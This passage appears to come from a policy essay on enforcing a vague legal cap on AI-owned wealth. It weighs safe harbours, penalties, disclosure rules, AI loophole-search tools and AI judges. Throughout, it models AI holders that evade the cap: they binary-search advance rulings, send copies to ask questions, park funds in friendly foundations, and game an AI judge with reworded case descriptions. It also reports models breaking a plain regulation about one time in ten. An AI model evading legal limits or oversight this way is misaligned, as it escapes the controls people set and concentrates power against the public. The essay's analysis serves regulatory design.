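A superhuman planner might also be able to predict judges. If it could guess the line to within about $100,000, it could hold more than $9.5 million even under threat of shutdown, as the table shows. But there are no cases on AI-owned wealth to learn from yet, and some doubt would remain even if the AI understood every judge perfectly. Suppose three of a court's ten judges would draw the line at $7 million and the other seven at $11 million. An AI that knows this still faces a 30 percent chance of losing if it holds $11 million, because it does not know which judge it will get. It would take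 that chance if the penalty were $1 million, but would stay at $7 million if the penalty were confiscation.

If AIs do learn to predict judges well, a vague cap loses much of its advantage over a numerical one. The same predictions that help honest holders comply would show other holders almost exactly how far they could go, and let them search for arrangements that judges would only just accept. Human officials would still be unsure where the line was.

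Third, most holders might face no real doubt because they would own too little for anyone to call it excessive. In the model, an AI with $6 million and a standard deviation of $1 million has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being over the limit. Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew (2019), in *When does tax avoidance result in tax uncertainty?*, found a similar pattern among companies, where those that avoided more tax carried significantly more uncertainty, especially if they had many patents or subsidiaries in tax havens. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, writes that people cope with uncertain facts every day and considers uncertain law less of a problem than lawyers usually suppose.

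This is probably right for small holders, but a successful AI would not stay small. If its wealth doubled every year, it would go from $2 million to $8 million in two years. The AIs whose cooperation matters most to human safety are also likely to be the richest, and so the closest to the limit.

Vagueness about ownership can affect small holders too. An AI with $2 million might advise a charity with $50 million. Depending on whether a court decided that the AI effectively controlled the charity's money, the AI would be either $8 million under the example cap or $42 million over it. Honest companies with many patents may face a similar difficulty, since Dyreng and colleagues used frequent patent filings as a sign of assets that are hard to price. An AI whose wealth was mostly software would have the same problem even if it did nothing aggressive.

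### Advance rulings, safe harbours and published examples

An authority can reduce doubt by issuing advance rulings. The AI describes a planned arrangement, and the authority decides whether the cap allows it. The decision binds the authority as long as the AI described the facts correctly. An advance ruling would let the AI that advises a charity find out whether the cap allows the work before taking it on.

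A planner could use the same service to find the limit. Suppose an AI knows only that the limit is between $7 million and $13 million. It asks whether $10 million is acceptable, and the answer halves the range. Six such questions narrow the range to less than $100,000. The authority could charge for rulings and answer only about transactions the AI had committed to carry out if approved, but copies of the AI could each ask a different question. Publishing every ruling would at least give honest holders the same information.

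With a safe harbour, a set of facts that the law promises to treat as compliant, a holder doesn't need to ask whether it complies. Suppose the authority promised never to challenge an AI holding less than $8 million. An AI that faced a $1 million fine would be sure of earning $800,000 by staying under the limit, compared with an expected $786,000 if it held $8.34 million and risked the fine. If the penalty were confiscation, it would prefer even a $7 million safe harbour to taking the risk.

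Safe harbours bring back the weakness of bright-line rules, because they give planners a new line to aim at. An AI with $20 million might move $12 million into a foundation and then claim the $8 million safe harbour. The authority could refuse the safe harbour to anyone who arranged its affairs to qualify, but honest holders would then be unsure again. A safer version might cover only AIs that hold nothing but cash and publicly traded shares and have no connection with any foundation, company or other AI. Most small holders could meet those conditions, and a planner would have to give up most of its useful tools to qualify.

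Published examples give less certainty but are harder to exploit. The authority might explain that a gift to an unrelated hospital on 30 December is acceptable, and that a gift to a foundation that pays the donor's computing bills is not. A holder planning either gift would know whether it was acceptable. A planner considering a foundation that paid a tenth of the donor's bills could guess from the examples but couldn't rely on the guess. If such examples halved the standard deviation in the model from $1 million to $500,000, an AI facing the fine would raise its holdings from $8.34 million to nearly $9 million.

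### Who has to prove abuse, and what a mistake costs

A legislature could also protect honest holders by making the authority prove that an arrangement is abusive. Suppose courts then ruled against an AI only when it was $1 million further over the line than before. The careful AI would hold $9.34 million instead of $8.34 million, but every planner would get the same extra million. Britain's double reasonableness test has a similar drawback, because it protects any arrangement that sensible people could defend.

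The evidence suggests that the burden of proof matters. Cowx and Kerr found that GAARs reduced avoidance most in countries where the taxpayer has to prove its case. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, a theoretical comparison of legal systems, concludes that a lower standard of proof can give people the strongest incentive to behave well, while a higher one makes sense if a society cares more about avoiding wrong judgments.

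An AI holder would also know far more about its own structures than the authority, so putting the whole burden of proof on the authority would reward complexity. A compromise is to make the authority prove abuse only when the AI disclosed the arrangement in advance, and to make the AI prove that any arrangement it hid was harmless.

The size of the penalty may matter more than the burden of proof. Calfee and Craswell distinguish a penalty based on all the harm a person caused from one based only on the part above the legal limit. When the penalty covers only the excess, a slight mistake brings a very small penalty, so people have much less reason to stay far below the limit.

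Suppose the authority charged an AI twice what it had earned on the excess, then gave it time to spend the excess or give it away. Each extra $100,000 earns the AI $10,000. At $10 million there is an even chance that the court will draw the line lower and charge $20,000, so the average cost is also $10,000. Growing is profitable only below $10 million, so the careful AI stops there despite the vague law, and an AI that is already far over no longer gains by growing further.

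This works only if the authority finds every breach. If it found one in ten, it would have to charge 20 times the gain to have the same effect, and an honest mistake would again be expensive. The legislature could reserve the higher charge for holdings the AI had not disclosed, since the authority does not have to search for the rest. Even then, the charge would deter only an AI that wants wealth just for its 10 percent return. An AI that wanted wealth for power might keep an extra $100 million for a year and pay twice the return on it.

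## Simulations and early trials: AI used by drafters, tax authorities and judges

An AI that can find gaps in a cap for a holder can also find them for the state. Researchers have built small systems that search laws for loopholes, look for avoidance in networks of companies and decide legal cases. Nobody has tested these systems on a law like the example cap, but the results give some idea of how far they could help the state offset a superhuman planner's advantage.

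### Searching a draft law for gaps

In 1998 an American appeals court ended a tax opinion by checking that it had not accidentally approved an exotic tax shelter. The check took two paragraphs and covered only a few possibilities. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would check more thoroughly. A judge's clerk or a congressional staffer would upload a draft, and the software would look for ways to combine it with existing tax law to cut someone's tax. Human lawyers would review the results, and the drafters could close any real gap before anyone used it.

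Checking one new law is much easier than searching all the old ones. If there are 100,000 existing statutes, rulings and cases, a new law forms 100,000 pairs with them, while they form about 5 billion pairs with each other. But a planner can run the same short search on the day the bill is published. There are also about 5 billion ways to combine the new law with two existing ones, so schemes of that kind are much harder to check for.

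One of the proposal's examples is a 1974 IRS ruling that when a company paid for another company's shares with its own, the recorded cost of the shares it received was zero. This looked bad for taxpayers, because a low cost means a larger taxable gain later, but the accounting firm PwC eventually found a use for it. American companies with cash in foreign subsidiaries owed tax if a subsidiary paid it to them as a dividend or spent it on shares in the American group. The tax on the shares depended on their recorded cost. So the foreign subsidiary gave its cash and some of its own shares to a new American subsidiary and received shares whose recorded cost was supposedly zero, which on PwC's reading made the tax zero too.

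The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, 32 years after issuing it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think their software would have caught the problem in 1974. They also think it would have warned Congress in 1997 that a Roth account could own an export company, as the Benensons' accounts later did. Both examples benefit from hindsight. A real search would have produced these warnings among many others, most of them probably false.

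The proposal tolerates false alarms in order to miss fewer real gaps, because tax lawyers are good at rejecting bad plans but poor at foreseeing clever ones. There could be many false alarms, since even the best model in the later Shelter Check tests accepted a third of the broken plans. If a bill set off 1,000 alarms and each took an hour to review, one lawyer would need about six months.

The drafters also have to find every gap, because a planner needs only one. If the example cap had 100 gaps and the drafters' AI had a 95 percent chance of finding each, it would miss five on average and have less than a 1 percent chance of finding all 100. Five gaps are still far better than 100, and a planner using the same model might miss the same five. But that protection would last only until a better model came out, so the legislature would have to repeat the search with each new model.

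### What it takes to put the law into code

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, 2025) built a working prototype that searches coded rules instead of legal text. They translated about a dozen laws and legal doctrines into Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from stated rules. In their simulation, an American company owns a patent that can earn $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. The company can set up subsidiaries in these countries or in Bermuda, and can license the patent or transfer it to them. A search program tried many thousands of sequences of these steps and calculated the after-tax profit from each.

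The researchers compared only plans that earned the full $1.13 billion from customers. If the tax rules had been neutral, these plans would all have left about the same profit, but the profits fell into four distinct groups. Plans in the most profitable group used one Dutch tax provision about three times each on average, compared with less than once in each of the other groups.

Another program then looked for what the most profitable plans had in common. It found a structure in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest of the group. This is the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. It relied partly on countries disagreeing about whether a company belongs where it operates or where its managers are.

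The program's description matched about 67 percent of the plans that counted as avoidance, and about 17 percent of the plans it flagged were innocent. The paper labels the 67 percent differently, but only this reading fits its other scores. An authority that banned everything matching the description would therefore have missed a third of the avoidance plans and banned some innocent ones.

The prototype also had an easier task than a drafter would. Fratrič and colleagues chose a famous scheme in advance and coded the laws it depended on, so the result shows that a search can rediscover a loophole when it is given all the relevant laws. A drafter wouldn't know which laws those are. American tax law has about 1.7 million words of statute and 11 million words of regulations. Blair-Stanek and colleagues thought coding all of it by hand would be prohibitively expensive, though neither team estimated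 the cost.

Fratrič and colleagues hoped that language models could translate laws into code, but found that even the larger ones made too many mistakes. Models have become much better at writing code since then, so this is probably less of an obstacle now. A harder problem is that somebody has to choose what each law means before coding it. The prototype lets users add several readings of the same law and search them all, which would help with a term like "net assets" but much less with "abusive".

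### A planner and an auditor that learn from each other

Once a law is in force, the state can use AI to look for avoidance as it happens. *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025), a master's-level thesis at MIT, simulated this with two language models. One acted as a tax planner, proposing transactions that would cut tax without arousing suspicion, and the other acted as an auditor, writing patterns for detecting avoidance. In a coevolutionary algorithm, each side keeps the attempts that do best against its opponent and varies them for the next round.

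The simulation centred on a known scheme, iBOB (Installment Bogus Optional Basis). Like Son of BOSS, it uses partnerships to inflate the recorded cost of an asset, so that a sale produces little taxable gain. The planner consistently found iBOB transactions, and also found versions that worked better than any previously known. As the auditor adapted, its patterns became more precise. The advantage swung back and forth between avoidance and enforcement.

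A likely reason is that a precise pattern describes only the scheme the auditor has just seen. When the planner changes a detail, the pattern no longer matches, and the auditor has to learn the new version. A broader pattern would be harder to evade but would catch more honest transactions. The same thing happened in the simulated contest over airline tickets and drug patents.

The auditor in the simulation could respond in every round, which a real authority cannot do. Detecting a gap and closing it are separate steps, and AI speeds up mainly the first. If a planner in the gaps-and-patches model finds 50 gaps a year and the legislature takes four years to close each one, 200 gaps are open at any time. If three of those years are spent noticing the gap and one passing a law, instant detection would cut that number to 50. The legislature would know about those 50, but people could still use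 them until the law passed.

A legislature could shorten the remaining year by letting the authority temporarily close a newly found gap at once and voting on it later. The rules could then change overnight for honest holders, but they would still know what the rule was on any given day, which they would not under a ban on "excessive" holdings.

### Compulsory disclosure when there is no adviser

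A tax authority's AI can analyse only the structures the authority knows about. Many governments therefore require people to report certain tax schemes before an audit would find them. The United States began in 1984 by requiring promoters to report schemes, according to *Indicator deep dive* (Michel, 2026), written for the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. Since 2000 taxpayers have also had to report some transactions. The rules cover specific schemes and general warning signs called hallmarks, such as an adviser who demands secrecy or charges a fee based on the tax saved.

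Britain also uses hallmarks. Its system gives each reported scheme a number, which users must enter on their tax returns so that officials can see who bought it. In the European Union, the DAC6 directive covers cross-border arrangements. Reports are currently due within 30 days of the scheme becoming available, being ready to use, or having its first step taken, whichever comes first, according to A&L Goodbody's *The DAC Recast Directive*. Britain dropped many of the DAC6 duties after Brexit and announced that it would adopt OECD rules instead, according to International Tax Review's *UK opts out of DAC6 to follow OECD rules after Brexit*.

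In November 2026 the Tax Justice Network updated its index of corporate tax havens, found that mandatory reporting of avoidance schemes had declined, and warned that AI was creating new difficulties for tax transparency. Reporting requirements may be cut further. Bloomberg Tax's *Advisers, Lawyers Push EU to Revise Cross-Border Tax Info Rules* (2026) reported in February that advisers were complaining about the cost of DAC6. *Less Red Tape Same Transparency* (Vlasceanu and Valerio, 2026) describes a proposal from the summer that would exempt most large multinationals and drop the hallmarks for secrecy, for fees linked to tax savings and for standardised schemes. The proposal would also extend the reporting deadline to 90 days.

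The case for the exemption is that these multinationals already face a minimum tax of 15 percent, which should make aggressive planning less worthwhile, and already file other detailed reports (Arthur Cox's *The Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation*). That is reasonable for corporate tax, but it wouldn't apply to a cap on AI wealth, because an AI holder that escapes the cap would owe no minimum tax.

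A reporting duty that fell only on advisers would be useless against an AI that does its own planning. Most current systems already address this problem because some companies design schemes in-house. DAC6 binds taxpayers as well as advisers (Kaeser, Orlic and Schnitger, *DAC 6 reporting requirements pose numerous compliance problems*). Under the proposed changes, a lawyer excused from reporting by professional privilege would still have to tell the client about the client's own duty (Grant Thornton, *DAC Recast*). A legislature could likewise place the duty on the AI holder.

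The general hallmarks would still be a problem because they describe dealings between an adviser and a client. An AI that plans for itself signs no secrecy agreement, pays no fee and can write new documents every time. Only the hallmarks that describe the transaction itself, such as converting highly taxed income into lightly taxed gains, would still apply. The hallmark for standardised schemes would remain somewhat useful if many holders got the same structure from the same company's model, but it is one of those the EU may drop.

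In 2022, Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed requiring taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers had found with AI, unless the tool was available to the general public. They worried that a large accounting firm would secretly build a powerful search tool for its best clients. Anyone can now pay to use Claude Fable 5, which ranked first for legal reasoning in the October 2026 update of Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, so the exemption would cover much of what the proposal was meant to catch. Without it, an AI holder would have to report everything it did.

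A trigger based on results would suit the example cap better. For instance, any holder with more than $8 million might have to report a transfer to someone who later pays the holder's costs. The timing would also have to change. If an AI set up a structure on 30 December and reversed it on 2 January, the report could arrive as late as 29 January under the 30-day rule, or 30 March under the 90-day rule.

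### AI judges

The Canadian anti-avoidance cases took about 13 years on average from the deal to the final judgment. An AI judge could decide in minutes and apply the same test to every holder. The American Arbitration Association, which handles private disputes, has already developed an AI platform that is supposed to make decisions much faster and cheaper, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

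Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a war crimes case that earlier researchers had put to professional judges and law students. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and in what the precedents held. Sympathy swayed the professional judges, while GPT-4o, like the students, followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Prompts that encouraged it to behave more like a human judge made no difference.

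In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran asked AI models which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. The models had to apply either a fixed rule, which chose the law of the place where the accident happened, or a standard, which chose the law of the state with the closest connection to the case. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and made some mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard.

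That kind of consistency would help an AI holder that wanted to obey a vague cap, because the result would no longer depend on which judge heard the case.

However, the accident case had a fairly clear answer, and Posner and Saran counted any departure from the straightforward reading as an error. When the law is a standard, a judge who departs from that reading may be using discretion the standard is meant to give. Posner has said that the models' consistency may be a weakness, since law students are rigid in the same way and few people would want them as judges. A general anti-avoidance rule depends on judges who will look past the straightforward reading. In *Deans Knight*, nobody had acquired control of the company on paper, and we can't tell from the experiments whether a model would still have ruled against the company.

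Models are also less consistent when the answer is unclear. For *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi, a law professor not involved in the tests of ambiguous tax law described earlier, had five contract disputes reworded 2,000 times each. The models' answers changed with the wording. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) ran a similar test on 138 insurance scenarios, with more controlled changes, and also found unstable answers. The models were wrong about a fifth of the time and gave no reliable sign of when to doubt them.

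Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the leading model on LegalBench in October 2026 still got about one answer in nine wrong, with a score of 88.56 percent. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether answers change when a question is reworded. Disputes over a vague cap would probably look more like Choi's contracts than like the car accident, because holders would tend to settle the clear cases.

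An AI judge whose rulings change with the wording of a case is easy to exploit. Suppose such a judge would accept a friendly foundation for 2 percent of the ways it could be described. A planner that privately tried 200 descriptions on a copy of the judge would have about a 98 percent chance of finding one that worked. The court could defend itself by rewording every case many times and adopting the majority ruling.

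But that defence makes the judge more predictable, so the planner can vary the foundation itself instead of its description. It might test thousands of charters on a copy of the judge and choose the approved one that leaves it the most control. Honest holders would benefit too, because they could use the same copy to check whether a planned gift was allowed. In effect, a predictable AI judge turns a vague standard into something close to a bright-line rule, with much the same advantages and weaknesses.

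Keeping the judge's model secret would slow planners down, but they could still learn from its rulings, and honest holders would lose the chance to check their plans. Choosing at random among several models would force a planner to find a plan that all of them would approve. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same legal texts may make the same ones.

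Human judges could hear appeals. Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that no algorithm can settle cases that are truly new, or cases where the facts are settled but it is unclear which side of the legal line they fall on (Legal Theory Blog, *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026). Early disputes over AI-owned wealth would often be both new and unclear in this way. Their argument doesn't show that human judges decide such cases well, but people may accept a human's decision more readily. Posner said that in a close case he would want "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

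Appeals would bring back the delay that AI judges were meant to remove. A legislature could limit the damage by letting an AI judge freeze disputed assets within days while a human court took longer to make the final decision. If the court disagreed with the AI judge, the holder would get the assets back with any returns earned during the freeze. Such a freeze would suit large transfers better than everyday payments, because an AI has to pay for computing to keep running.

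### Building AI holders that follow the purpose of the law

All these tools are designed for a holder who wants to get around the cap. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building AI agents that obey the law in the first place, even when the people they work for tell them to break it. Kolt places this proposal within the wider field of legal alignment, which also aims to make AI systems respect the values behind the law.

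Under the example cap, an AI that only obeyed the law's words could still use the friendly foundation. If it also followed the law's purpose, it would see that using the foundation left it in control of the money, and would give the money to the hospital instead.

Training an AI to do this resembles training a judge. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and AI models both extend patterns from past cases to new ones, and need values to choose when several answers fit the past equally well. He discusses training on written principles and on collections of decided cases. An authority enforcing a cap could supply both, for example by stating the cap's purpose in the statute and publishing worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable gifts.

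If this succeeded, the cap would matter much less. Salib and Goldstein would directly forbid the conduct that makes a rich AI dangerous, such as buying weapons. An AI that reliably followed the purpose of those prohibitions could own $1 billion without posing that danger. An AI willing to work around them would probably work around the cap as well, so the cap would mainly constrain the AIs that least needed it. Some reasons for a cap would remain, since people might object to AIs owning most of the economy even if the AIs behaved well.

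Following the purpose of a law also requires knowing what that purpose is. The judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed about this in *Deans Knight*, and a developer would have a commercial reason to train its models towards whichever reading let the developer keep more wealth. Kolt adds that AI agents will help to write and interpret the law that governs them. An AI that helped a legislature draft the cap would have some influence over the cap's purpose.

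There is also no good evidence yet that developers can make such systems reliable. In the printer toner experiment, even the most obedient model broke a plainly worded regulation about one time in ten. A small share of failures could matter a great deal, because the wealth of AIs that ignore the cap keeps growing. For example, 1,000 AI holders might have $10 million each, with 990 respecting the cap and staying at that amount. If the other ten double their wealth every year, after seven years they will own $12.8 billion in total, compared with $9.9 billion for the other 990.
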